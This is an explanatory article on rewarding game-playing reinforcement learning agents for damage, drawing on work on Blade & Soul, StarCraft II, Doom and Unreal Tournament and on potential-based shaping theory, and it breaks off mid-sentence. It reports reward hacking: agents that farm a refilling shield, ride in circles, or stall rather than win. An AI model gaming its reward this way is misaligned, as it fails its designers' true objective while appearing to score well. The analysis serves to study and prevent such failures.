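# Reward shaping from in-game damage: how damage-based rewards help game-playing agents learn, and how they mislead them

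## Why designers pay agents for damage

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Researchers often test the method on video games because they can run a game many thousands of times at little expense, and it ends with a clear winner. Fighting games, shooters and strategy games also track everyone's health, and many designers use this to calculate the reward. They add to the reward for each point of health the program takes from an opponent, and usually subtract from it for each point the program loses. A program trained this way can learn to fight in games where it would otherwise learn nothing, but it can also become very good at dealing damage without becoming good at winning.

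### One fight, ten decisions a second

*Blade & Soul* is an online role-playing game with one-on-one duels, in which each player has three minutes to bring the other's health to zero. In *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019) trained programs that won 62% of their matches against professional players.

The agent is the program that chooses a fighter's actions. Ten times a second, it receives the state and picks an action; each such cycle is a step. The state is a description of the situation that includes health, the distance between the fighters, the time left, and how long until each skill is ready again. An action combines a skill, a movement (one of eight directions or standing still), and one of two facings. About eight skills are available at a typical moment, so the agent has about 144 possible actions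 (8 × 9 × 2). Its rule for choosing among them is its policy, which here is a neural network that assigns a probability to each action. Training changes the network. One match is an episode and lasts 1,200 steps on average.

Training aims at the largest possible return, which is the sum of the rewards over the episode with later rewards discounted:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

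The discount factor $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Oh and colleagues set it to 0.995, which at ten steps a second halves a reward's weight about every 14 seconds. Their agent receives a reward of 10 for a win, but at the start of an average match, which lasts 1,200 steps, that win is worth only 10 × 0.995¹²⁰⁰, or about 0.024. A hit that removes 5% of the opponent's health gives a reward of 0.5. If it lands one second from now, it is worth 0.48, about twenty times as much as the win.

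### One result for two thousand decisions

Without the rewards for health, the agent receives only +1 for a win or −1 for a loss after 2,000 decisions. A win doesn't show which of those decisions deserve the credit. This is the credit assignment problem, which *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces to Marvin Minsky's 1961 remark that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions".

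As an invented but plausible example, suppose a well-timed dodge around decision 700 raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%. To tell that effect from luck, we could compare matches with and without the dodge. If the effect has size $\delta$ and the outcome has standard deviation $\sigma$, a gap of two standard errors takes $8\sigma^2/\delta^2$ matches of each kind. For wins, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.01, so the comparison takes 20,000 matches with the dodge and 20,000 without. Now suppose the dodge also saves five health points over the following second, and luck changes health in that second by a standard deviation of five points. Using health instead of wins, the comparison takes only eight matches of each kind.

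The gap arises because the 1,999 other decisions all add noise to the final result, while only about ten add noise to the health count one second later. Real algorithms need far fewer matches than this calculation suggests, because they adjust all the decisions at once and generalise between similar states rather than running a separate experiment for each decision. They still face the same difference in noise. *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also makes the point that, in practice, carrying a final win or loss back to early decisions takes a great deal of data.

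All of this assumes that the agent sometimes wins, but a beginner starts out with more or less random actions. In a duel where the first fighter to land ten hits wins, and each hit has a 10% chance of being the beginner's and a 90% chance of being the opponent's, the beginner wins about one match in 250,000. Every other match ends in the same −1, so the agent can't tell a slightly better attempt from a worse one. Yet the beginner lands at least one hit in 65% of matches, so a designer who rewards hits gives it something to learn from almost at once.

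Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play *StarCraft II* and, in one set of experiments, rewarded them only for the outcome of the game. The agents acted about three times a second for up to 30 minutes, so a game could involve about 5,400 decisions. After 600 million training steps, none had learned to win against the easiest built-in opponent. The most successful agent had learned to force a tie by lifting its buildings out of the enemy's range until time ran out. These results reflect the algorithms of 2017, and the effect of an outcome-only reward also depends on the opponent. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) reports that a win/loss reward did about as well as a handcrafted one against weak computer opponents, but worse against a strong one.

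Designers can make wins more common through self-play, where the agent fights copies of itself and so wins about half of the matches that don't end in a draw. Oh and colleagues used a pool of the agent's earlier versions as opponents. But self-play doesn't solve the credit problem, and early wins can be misleading. According to *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an agent early in training often wins the bomb-laying game Pommerman because its opponent has blown itself up, and the reward then reinforces whatever the agent happened to be doing.

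### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and what the designer wants

A sparse reward arrives only at rare events, such as the end of a match, while a dense reward arrives at many steps, for instance with every point of damage. Reward shaping adds rewards to the one for the real goal so that the agent learns faster. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a technique inspired by animal training. One form, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged, but ordinary damage rewards may change it.

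The true objective is what the designer wants the agent to achieve. In most games that is winning, and Vinyals and colleagues call the win/tie/loss signal "the real reward that we care about". A proxy reward is the measurable quantity on which the designer trains the agent instead. *Action Guidance* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives a chess example in which an agent that receives +1 for every piece it captures may learn to capture as many pieces as it can while losing the game. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high proxy reward but fails the true objective.

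Huang and Ontañón also measured the benefits and drawbacks of reward shaping in µRTS, a simplified strategy game. In one task, the agent had to produce as many combat units as possible, which first required harvesting resources and building a barracks. With a sparse reward of +1 per combat unit, agents produced an average of 0.00 units over ten training runs. With additional rewards for harvesting and building, they produced an average of 9.57.

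Shaping helped much less when the task was to defeat an opponent that moved mostly at random. On a scale from −1 (always losing) to +1 (always winning), agents with the sparse reward averaged −0.07 and agents with the shaped reward 0.08. A likely reason is that the shaped reward gave 5 points for winning the match and 7 for each combat unit, so two more soldiers earned nearly three times as much as a victory. In a typical game, the shaped agent had workers, a barracks and soldiers but still had not won at time step 6,000. Huang and Ontañón guided another agent with the shaped reward at first, then left it to learn from match results alone. That agent was about to win at step 440.

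### The general formula

Most damage rewards draw on the same few signals: health removed from the opponent, health lost by the agent, kills, a bonus for winning, and a small penalty for each step that passes. The core of them fits on one line:

$$r = a \times (\text{damage dealt}) - b \times (\text{damage taken}) + c \times (\text{win})$$

Here "win" is +1 after a victory, −1 after a defeat and 0 at every step before the end. Designers use the weight $a$ to encourage attacking, and $b$ to encourage blocking, dodging and keeping a safe distance. If $b$ is large compared with $a$, the agent may do best by avoiding the fight altogether. The weight $c$ is used to reward winning, the true objective. Its size matters only relative to the damage reward available. If an agent can collect 50 points of damage reward in a match, a win bonus of 1 will hardly affect what it learns.

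In *Blade & Soul*, Oh and colleagues used a health scale of 0 to 10 and set $a$ and $b$ to 1 and $c$ to 10 in the basic reward. A win therefore adds as much reward as removing the opponent's full health bar. Before discounting, an agent that wins with 3 health left receives 10 − 7 + 10 = 13, and one that loses after removing 6 of the opponent's health receives 6 − 10 − 10 = −14.

Other designers choose different terms and weights for the formula. *DIAMBRA Arena* (2022), a training platform for fighting games, bases its default reward only on health values, so the agent gains reward when it deals damage and loses reward when it takes damage. *FightLadder* (2024), a set of fighting games for comparing agents, gives damage dealt three times the weight of damage taken in some games and equal weight in others. It also adds a final bonus based on the winner's remaining health.

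The penalty per step discourages stalling. *Diversity-based Deep Reinforcement Learning Towards Multidimensional Difficulty for Fighting Game AI* (2022) reports that without one, the agents did not behave reasonably, since they could stall or get stuck repeating a loop of actions. Oh and colleagues used the same penalty to control aggression. Their aggressive agent lost 0.008 per step, their balanced agent 0.004 and their defensive agent nothing. They also penalized the aggressive agent most for standing far from its opponent, and had the defensive one weight its own health against the opponent's at 6 to 4. Matches lasted an average of 67 seconds for the aggressive agent, 92 for the balanced one and 180 for the defensive one. The limit is 180 seconds, so the defensive agent must have reached it nearly every time. Because all these settings changed together, the results don't show how much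 of the difference comes from the time penalty.

Designers often set the weights once, but in a dynamic reward the weights change. Within a match, a weight can depend on the game clock, so that the same hit earns a smaller reward in the twentieth minute than in the first. The designer can also gradually lower the weight on damage over the course of training, so that the agent's main source of reward shifts from hits to wins as it gains experience.

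### Reward, observation and evaluation measure

Researchers can use damage in three ways that are easy to confuse. It can be part of the reward, or part of the observation, which is the information about the state that the agent receives before it acts. It can also be an evaluation measure, which researchers compute to judge the agent and which the agent need never receive.

*Faynt* (Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2026) uses damage as a network input, a reward and an evaluation measure. It presents two agents, one larger and one smaller, for the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee, which counts damage upward as a percentage and resets the count when a fighter loses a life. The network receives each fighter's percentage as an input. During reinforcement learning, the agent earns 0.01 for each point of damage it deals and 1 for each life it takes, and loses the same amounts when it takes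 damage or loses a life, so 100 points of damage count as much as one life. The evaluation also reports damage received per minute.

The order of training shows why it is worth distinguishing damage as a measure from damage as a reward. Before any reinforcement learning, both agents learned by imitating recorded human matches, first a broad sample and then increasingly the play of high-ranked winners. Over that second stage, the larger agent's damage received fell from 106.4 to 95.8 points per minute, and its share of wins in a fixed set of 152 games rose from 45.4% to 80.9%. This stage used no rewards, so damage was only a measure, and it improved along with the win rate.

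In the reinforcement learning that followed, one run of the smaller agent cut the damage it received by more than two thirds within about eleven hours, though Janati and colleagues had changed several settings at once, so the cause is uncertain. The drop is also weaker evidence of better play than it looks, because the agent was by then being rewarded for avoiding damage, and the drop mainly shows that it had learned to do so. Wins are a more independent check, because the reward had no term for winning and no agent ever won a training match, since those matches had no limit on lives and no timer. In evaluation, the smaller agent won 240 of 244 same-character games against fourteen existing agents. Those opponents acted with a built-in delay and Faynt did not, but it also won all 68 games against an opponent without a delay.

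An agent can also observe damage without being rewarded for it. If the designer rewards only wins, the agent can still learn that a nearly empty enemy health bar usually comes shortly before a win.

Damage is most useful as a measure when no agent wins. *DSLE* (Gezgin, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods, including random play, on five boss fights from the action game Dark Souls, and every method had a win rate of zero on four of the bosses. The paper therefore also reports damage dealt and survival time. Some agents died in under ten seconds, while others survived for about a minute but did almost no damage, so survival time alone would have made a stalemate look like progress.

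## A duel calculated by hand: when farming damage beats winning

Suppose an agent fights an enemy that has 60 health and a 40-point shield and never hits back. The agent deals 10 damage a step and must deplete the shield before it can damage the health. Whenever the agent stays away, the shield refills at 4 points a step, so an empty shield takes ten steps to refill. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each point of damage to the shield or health, and a bonus $W$ for winning. The discount factor is 0.99. This duel is invented, but agents in *StarCraft II* have learned to exploit refilling shields in much the same way.

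### Killing the enemy or farming its shield

An agent that attacks without a break wins in ten steps. Its first hit earns 10, its second 9.9 after discounting, and so on. The tenth hit also brings the win bonus:

$$10\,(1 + 0.99 + \dots + 0.99^{9}) + 0.99^{9}\,W \approx 95.6 + 0.914\,W$$

The agent can also farm the shield. It strips the shield in four steps, retreats for ten steps while the shield refills, and starts again. The four hits are worth 39.4, and each further round is worth the previous one times 0.99¹⁴. If the agent does this for ever, its return is

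$$\frac{39.404}{1 - 0.99^{14}} \approx 300.2$$

Killing at once beats farming only if $W$ is more than about 224, over twice the damage reward that a straightforward kill can earn. With the ratio from *Blade & Soul*, where a win counts for as much as a full health bar, $W$ would be 100 and the kill would return 187, so the agent would farm.

Even a bonus of 224 is too low if the agent first brings the enemy down to its last 10 health with the shield gone. One more hit would then give an immediate reward of $10 + W$, while waiting for the shield to refill and farming it forever is worth 0.99¹⁰ × 300.2, or about 271.5. The bonus therefore has to exceed about 262, or slightly more if the agent returns before the shield is full.

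Raising the discount factor makes the problem worse. A designer might raise it because the agent undervalues distant wins, but this also gives more weight to distant rounds of farming. With a discount factor of 0.999, farming forever is worth about 2,871, and the win bonus needed to beat it rises from 224 to about 2,800.

### A win rate of 100%

Real matches end, so the duel now has a limit of 150 steps. The agent can farm for ten rounds, which take 140 steps, and kill the enemy in the last ten steps. This plan returns 250.1 + 0.224$W$, which is 272.5 when $W = 100$, against 187 for the immediate kill. The agent prefers to wait whenever $W$ is below 224, the same threshold as before, because the plan's return is a weighted average of the returns from farming forever and killing at once.

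Both agents win every match, so the problem shows up in match length and total damage, not in the win rate. The slow agent takes 150 steps to win and deals 500 points of damage to an enemy that starts with 100 health, while the other agent wins in ten steps.

The delay also leaves the agent no time to recover from a miss. If it later meets an opponent that dodges one attack in twenty, it lands all ten of its final hits in only about 60% of matches and runs out of time in the rest. The agent that attacks from the start has 140 steps to spare for a second try.

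### Charging for the refilled shield

An obvious fix is to subtract 1 from the reward for each point the shield regains. If the agent kills at once, the shield never refills, so that return stays the same. A round of farming still earns 39.4 from the hits, but the agent then loses 4 a step for ten steps, a discounted loss of 36.7. Each round now nets 2.66, and farming forever returns about 20. Killing at once is now better, even without a win bonus.

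The small gain remains because the penalty comes after the reward, so the agent discounts the penalty more. Without discounting, each round would total exactly zero.

An earlier experiment with a simulated bicycle showed what happens without such a charge. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), this failure motivated Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) to work out which shaping rewards are safe.

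Klassen (2016), in lecture slides named after the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, simplifies the bicycle example to a short line of positions. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step in the right direction gives an extra 3. A step forwards and a step back therefore total 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth for long enough collects more reward than it would by reaching the goal. If each step backwards also loses 3, the pair totals 2 − 4 = −2, the same as two steps without the added rewards.

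### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the discounted change in potential on top of its normal reward:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For the duel, we can define the potential as the negative of the enemy's remaining health plus shield. It starts at −100 and reaches 0 when the enemy dies. A first hit raises it from −100 to −90, which gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−90) + 100 = 10.9. If the agent retreats from an enemy with an empty shield, the first step of the shield refilling lowers the potential from −60 to −64, which gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−64) + 60 = −3.36.

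The rule works because the payments cancel one another along the way. Over a match of $N$ steps they add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each state between the first and the last appears twice in the sum. The step into it adds its discounted potential and the step out of it subtracts the same amount, so the two cancel, which is called telescoping. If the potential is zero where the match ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. If the match never ends, the last term shrinks to zero, provided that $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In both cases the agent receives the same total from shaping whatever it does, which is 100 in the duel.

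Adding the same amount to every policy's return leaves their ranking unchanged, so the guarantee covers more than the best policy. As Klassen notes, a policy that is nearly optimal with the shaping is also nearly optimal without it.

The following table gives the return of four plans in the duel under each reward.

| Plan | Damage dealt | Damage dealt minus shield refilled | Potential-based shaping |
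|---|---|---|---|
| Kill at once | 95.6 + 0.914$W$ | 95.6 + 0.914$W$ | 100 + 0.914$W$ |
| Farm for 140 steps, then kill | 250.1 + 0.224$W$ | 38.7 + 0.224$W$ | 100 + 0.224$W$ |
| Farm for ever | 300.2 | 20.3 | 100 |
| Stand still for ever | 0 | 0 | 100 |

With potential-based shaping, the immediate kill ranks first for any win bonus above zero. The ranking is the same as with the win bonus alone.

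Standing still earns a shaping reward of 100 because the potential is negative. While the enemy is untouched, each step of waiting earns 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1, and 1 per step forever is worth 100 at this discount factor. This reward can't make waiting better than winning, because every other plan eventually earns the same 100. It can still mislead an agent that is just starting to learn.

Subtracting reward when the enemy's shield refills makes the damage reward $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, which is potential-based shaping without the discount factor. Without that factor, the agent loses 1% of the enemy's remaining health and shield at each step, so it has an added reason to hurry. If it waits forty steps for an opening and then kills the enemy, its damage return falls from 95.6 to 64.0, while the return from potential-based shaping stays at 100. Hurrying does no harm against an enemy that never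 hits back, but it could against one that does. Grześ (2017) points out in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that a designer who drops the discount factor would have to fit the shaping to the particular game to be sure of leaving the best policy unchanged.

### What the theorem says about other rewards

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, which is easy to overstate. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on choosing input features for machine learning, restates the theorem in full. It concerns a shaping reward $F(s, a, s')$, which may depend on the state, the action and the next state, and it has two halves:

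- If $F$ is potential-based, every policy that is optimal with the shaping is also optimal without it.
- If no potential $\Phi$ satisfies $F(s, a, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, then there exist a transition function and a reward function for which no policy that is optimal with the shaping is optimal without it.

The transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action. When there is no discounting, the theorem requires this function to be "proper", meaning that every policy eventually reaches an end state. In that case, the formula need not hold for steps that start in the end state.

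A reward for damage dealt fails the test. Waiting beside an untouched enemy earns no reward, so $\gamma\Phi - \Phi$ must be zero for that state, which means its potential must be zero. A round of farming starts and ends in that state, so its rewards would also have to add up to zero, but they add up to 39.4.

The converse then implies only that this reward misleads the agent in at least one possible game, not necessarily in every game or in the one the designer cares about. If the enemy had no shield and no way to heal, there would be nothing to farm, and the damage reward would favour a quick kill. The penalty for refilled shield isn't potential-based either, yet it ranks the immediate kill highest. A designer who knows the game well can safely use rewards that the theorem doesn't cover, but must check each game separately.

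The original proof also assumes that any state can follow any other, which is rarely true in games. In the duel, for example, no single step takes the enemy from full health to death. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves the converse under the weaker condition that whenever two different states can come next, different actions can lead to them. The duel meets this condition because attacking and waiting lead to different states.

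### Every ending needs a potential of zero

After the sum telescopes, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ remains at the end of a match. The agent's actions help decide where the match ends, so this term can change the ranking of policies unless it is the same for all of them. Grześ gives an example with two endings. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. From a state with potential zero, moving to the first ending gives a shaped reward of 100 + 10$\gamma$, and moving to the second gives 1,000$\gamma$. An agent maximizing shaped reward chooses the second ending for any discount factor above 10/99, or about 0.1.

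His solution is to set the potential to zero wherever a match stops, even if it stops only because time has run out. The same state can have a different potential mid-match.

In the duel, the potential is already zero when the enemy dies, but not when the agent dies or time runs out. Suppose the enemy can now fight back, and the reward is 10 for a win, -10 for a loss and 0 for a draw. One agent lands nine hits and dies in the same step as the ninth, leaving the enemy with 10 health. Another never attacks and survives to a draw at step 150. If the designer forgets to set the potential to zero at these two endings, the loser's return is 81.6, which is higher than the survivor's 77.9. With the potential set to zero, the loser gets 90.8 and the survivor gets 100.

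When an agent loses, resetting the potential cancels the credit for damage. An agent that dies after dealing 90 damage receives the same total from shaping as one that dies without landing a hit. Because the potential used here is negative, the last step of a lost match gives the agent a reward equal to the health and shield the enemy had left just before it, which brings every total up to 100. An agent that dies while the enemy is untouched receives the whole 100 at that moment.

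A beginner wouldn't yet know, as an experienced agent would, that it can collect the same 100 by surviving. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that large positive rewards at the end of an episode can make an agent concentrate its exploration on ending the episode in any way it can. Large negative rewards can keep it away from all endings, including the one it should be looking for.

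They study the effect of adding a constant to the potential of every state except the endings. Adding 100 in the duel makes the potential equal to the damage dealt so far, minus any shield refilled. The shaping rewards then sum to 0 for every plan instead of 100, so the ranking of plans stays the same, but the individual rewards make more sense. The first hit earns 9.9. Waiting beside an untouched enemy earns nothing, and waiting beside a damaged one earns a small negative reward. An agent that dies after dealing 40 damage loses 40 in its last step.

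In this version, however, the killing blow ends the match, so the agent loses the 90 points of potential it had built up. The winning step looks good to a beginner only if the win bonus is larger than 90. The designer can also shrink the potential: if each point of damage counts for 0.1, for example, a bonus above 9 is enough. Müller and Kudenko derive such limits for tasks with a goal. They also show that no constant removes every wrong signal when the potential can change by very small amounts. If the agent has already dealt 90 damage, a step that adds less than about 0.9 points still gives it a negative shaping reward.

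### Shaping as a choice of starting values

If potential-based shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, it can help only by changing how the agent finds a good one. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed how it does this. His proof is for Q-learning, which keeps a table with one number for each action in each state. This number, the Q-value, estimates the return the agent will get if it takes that action and then plays as well as it can. After every step, the algorithm moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state.

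Two agents learn from the same experience. The shaped agent starts with zeros in its table and receives the shaping reward. The unshaped agent starts with the potential of each state in its table, so its estimates are −100 for an untouched enemy and −90 after one hit. When the shaped agent lands its first hit, it receives 10.9, so its estimate of 0 is too low by 10.9. The unshaped agent receives nothing for the same hit, but the discounted estimate for the state it reaches is 0.99 × (−90) = −89.1, so its estimate of −100 is also too low by 10.9.

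Wiewiora proves by induction that the two corrections stay equal at every later step, so the tables always differ by exactly the potential of each state. Since that difference is the same for every action in a state, it doesn't affect which action has the highest Q-value. The two agents behave identically as long as they choose actions by comparing Q-values, as most reinforcement learning agents of this kind do, including those that sometimes act at random to explore.

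A potential is therefore a first guess at how good each state is. A good guess speeds up learning, because the agent doesn't have to wait for a win to learn that an enemy on 10 health is a better prospect than one on 100. The ideal guess is the state's true value, which is the return from following the best policy from there. With that potential, the best action in any state earns a shaped reward of exactly zero, and every worse action earns less.

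A bad guess can slow learning. With the negative potential from the duel, an agent that happens to try waiting first receives 1, so waiting now looks better than attacking, which still has an estimate of 0. The agent keeps waiting until it randomly chooses to attack. Wiewiora notes that when the starting values are too low, the time an agent needs to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the task.

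Müller and Kudenko measured how much the starting Q-values matter even when the potential is ideal. Their agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid, with the true values as its potential. It soon learned to reach the far corner when its Q-values started at 0, but when they started at 1 or −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps.

The equivalence is exact only for agents that store their estimates in a table. Most agents that play modern video games use neural networks, where changing the estimate for one state also changes it for others, and Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the equivalence holds for these networks. The theorem about the ranking of policies still holds, because it concerns only the game and its rewards. It holds even if the potential changes during training, provided that the designer uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the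 new one for the state it enters.

The equivalence also shows that potential-based shaping can't give an agent a lasting preference for a more violent match over a better chance of winning. The starting values raise or lower the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, and they matter less as experience replaces them. They may still decide between two policies that are equally good at winning, or affect how the agent plays if training stops early.

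A designer who wants such a style has to change what the agent is trying to maximize, as the penalty per step in *Blade & Soul* did. Müller and Kudenko point out that a constant penalty can change the best policy in any task that ends, even though the penalty for each step is the same whatever the agent does. A shorter match incurs fewer penalties, so the agent gains by finishing the fight early even when patience would have given it a better chance of winning.

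## Doom and Unreal Tournament: dense rewards that make shooting learnable

The score in the first-person shooter *Doom* gives an untrained agent little to learn from. In a deathmatch, players hunt one another around a map and rejoin soon after they die. The score is the number of kills minus the number of suicides, which are common because a rocket's blast also hurts the player who fired it. To get a kill, an agent has to find an enemy, aim and often hit it with a slow rocket, and an agent acting at random rarely does all of this. Researchers train agents through ViZDoom, a version of *Doom* that sends the screen image to a program and carries out the actions the program chooses.

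### A Doom agent with no reward for damage dealt

In *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lample and Chaplot (2016) trained a Doom agent named Arnold. It gained reward for a kill and lost reward for a suicide, as in the score. Lample and Chaplot then added three smaller terms:

- a reward for picking up health, weapons or ammunition
- a penalty for losing health, whether to an enemy or to lava
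- a penalty for shooting or losing ammunition

The listed rewards do not include damage dealt, so the weight $a$ in the general formula for damage rewards is zero. The agent earns nothing for a rocket that wounds an enemy without killing it, and still incurs the ammunition penalty.

These rewards trained only the network that fights. A separate navigation network takes over when no enemy is in sight or the agent runs out of ammunition. It was trained on a map without enemies, with rewards for picking up items, a penalty for walking on lava, and a small reward proportional to the distance travelled since the last step.

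Designers still give separate skills separate rewards, and some of those rewards include damage. In a team combat game, *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026) gives one skill a reward of 10 for a health pickup and nothing for damage dealt or kills. Three other skills get 0.05 for each point of damage dealt and 3 for each kill, so a kill counts as much as 60 points of damage.

Arnold's input was a 108 by 60 pixel image of the screen, and it made about seven decisions per second of game time. The discount factor was 0.99, which halves a reward's weight about every ten seconds. At first all of Arnold's actions were random, but Lample and Chaplot reduced the random share to 10% over the first million steps. Training the whole model took up to a week.

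The agent and twenty people then each played alone against ten of the game's built-in bots for three minutes. The agent averaged 27.6 kills and 2.0 suicides, compared with 12.6 and 3.6 for the people. In five-minute matches between the agent and people, the agent averaged 8.0 kills and the people 5.5.

Stronger human players would probably have beaten Arnold. *ViZDoom Competitions* (Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski, 2018) describes two tournaments between Doom agents, held in 2016 and 2017. It reports that no agent in the first came close to human competence, and that one of its authors could consistently beat every agent in the second, including updated versions of Arnold.

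Lample and Chaplot tested Arnold with and without the navigation network, but did not test it without the smaller reward terms. Their results therefore show that an agent with these rewards can learn to fight well, but not how much the rewards helped.

### Ammunition, items and health

Lample and Chaplot's first agents, which used a single network, fired constantly in case an enemy walked into the line of fire. A small penalty for using ammunition did not stop this, and agents given a large penalty never fired.

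An invented example shows why no penalty in between would have worked. Suppose an enemy is in the line of fire 10% of the time, and a shot then has a 20% chance of killing it. If the agent can't recognise enemies, each shot it takes has a 2% chance of a kill. With a reward of 1 per kill, firing raises its expected reward only if the penalty per shot is below 0.02, so it learns either to fire all the time or not at all. An agent that can tell when an enemy is in the line of fire would learn to fire only then, with any penalty between 0 and 0.2.

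Lample and Chaplot also concluded that the agents couldn't detect enemies well enough. During training, they had the fighting network predict whether an enemy was on the screen and corrected its predictions using information from the game engine. After 65 hours of training, the network reached more than 4 kills per death, compared with fewer than 2 without this extra task.

A reward for picking up items could lead an agent to collect them instead of fighting. Arnold's results on a small map with many bots fit this. With the navigation network, it picked up 46 items in fifteen minutes, up from 14, but its kills fell from 167 to 138 and its score, which subtracts suicides from kills, fell from 152 to 128. Lample and Chaplot treat the change as an improvement because deaths fell from 36 to 25, which raised the number of kills per death. Each version played for only fifteen minutes, so some of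 the drop in kills could be chance.

The navigation network raised the agent's average number of kills from 32 to 43 on larger maps that the agent had not seen in training. Players start with only a pistol on these maps, so finding a better weapon matters more. Collecting items also helped Marvin win the known-map event in 2017. Marvin took more hits than any other agent but died least often, because it picked up so much armour and so many medical kits. It may have learned this habit by imitation, since its designer first trained it on recordings of human games.

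For Arnold, the other side effects are only predictions. A penalty for lost health could teach an agent to avoid fights, but Lample and Chaplot don't report this. An agent rewarded for distance could run back and forth, like the simulated cyclist that rode in circles, but Lample and Chaplot found that the distance reward helped their agent explore and stopped it from turning in circles. Their early single-network agents tended to stay in one area and wait for enemies, though they don't link this to any particular reward. Splitting the agent into two networks reduced the problem.

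### Unreal Tournament: a hit that counts for the wrong shot

Rewarding hits gives an agent feedback more often than rewarding kills, but a hit can register after the agent has chosen its next action. Glavin and Madden (2018), in *Learning to Shoot in First Person Shooter Games by Stabilizing Actions*, studied this problem in the shooter Unreal Tournament 2004. Their agent received a reward of 250 whenever the game recorded a hit on its opponent, however much damage the hit did, and lost 1 when it shot and missed. An earlier version used the amount of damage as the reward, but its results varied widely and did not clearly improve with practice.

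The agent learned only where to aim an assault rifle. Every quarter of a second, it chose one of 44 aim points on or around the opponent, based on the opponent's distance, movement and facing direction. These gave 1,184 possible situations, and the agent kept an estimate for each aim point in each situation.

Suppose the agent aims at the opponent's chest and fires. A quarter of a second later, it aims above the head. The game registers the hit from the first shot only then, so the agent receives the reward of 250 while it is aiming too high. It raises its estimate for the bad aim point and is more likely to choose it again.

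Glavin and Madden used SARSA(λ), a learning algorithm that also applies part of each correction to earlier actions. In the standard form of the algorithm, that share is multiplied by the discount factor and by λ for each step back. With their settings of 0.5 and 0.9, the shot at the chest gets only 45% as much credit as the shot over the head.

Glavin and Madden's main solution was to hold each aim point for three steps. If hits register one step late, the agent credits the right aim point on two of the three steps, whereas an agent that changes its aim at every step always credits the wrong one. The aim point moves with the opponent, so the agent can still follow a running target. The researchers tried holding it for two to ten steps, and three gave the best accuracy.

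They also tried to encourage sustained fire by grouping hits. The agent stored everything that happened during an exchange of fire and updated its estimates at the end. A miss earned −1, a hit between two misses earned 125, a hit at either end of a run of hits earned 250, and a hit inside a run earned 500. The sequence miss, hit, hit, hit, miss, hit, miss therefore gave rewards of −1, 250, 500, 250, −1, 125 and −1.

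The following table compares four versions of the agent. Glavin and Madden trained each version ten times against one of the game's built-in opponents, and each run lasted until the agent had died 1,500 times.

| Version | Hits per life | Accuracy | Kills per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| New aim point at every step | 13.4 | 25.3% | 0.86 |
| New aim point at every step, grouped hits | 13.0 | 24.8% | 0.82 |
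| Aim point held for three steps | 26.2 | 38.3% | 2.18 |
| Aim point held for three steps, grouped hits | 25.6 | 38.5% | 2.17 |

Holding the aim point accounts for nearly all of the improvement. By the end, the agent that held its aim and grouped its hits fired 46% of its shots at three neighbouring central aim points, compared with 13% for the agent that used neither technique. Holding the aim likely helps by crediting delayed hits more accurately, but it also makes the agent learn from each experience three times, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

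Grouping made little difference to play, but it cut the average reward per life from 6,513 to 3,754 because many hits came one at a time and so earned half as much as before. Comparing the versions by total reward would have made grouping look very harmful.

The agent that held its aim without grouping landed about twelve hits for every kill, so rewarding hits gave it about twelve times as many positive rewards as rewarding kills would have. Glavin and Madden did not train an agent on kills alone, so they did not measure the benefit of this extra feedback. The penalty for missing was too small to matter, since even at 25% accuracy the agent lost only 3 units of reward for every 250 it gained. Such a small penalty would leave a *Doom* agent firing at nothing, but this agent chose only where to aim, not whether to shoot.

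### Predicting health, ammunition and kills

Designers usually have to choose the weights on health, ammunition and kills before training begins. In *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future*, Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2016) trained a Doom agent whose weights they could change afterwards. For each possible action, its network predicts how much ammunition, health and the number of kills will change over the next few seconds. After playing on, the agent compares the predictions with what happened and corrects the network. It then chooses the action with the highest weighted sum:

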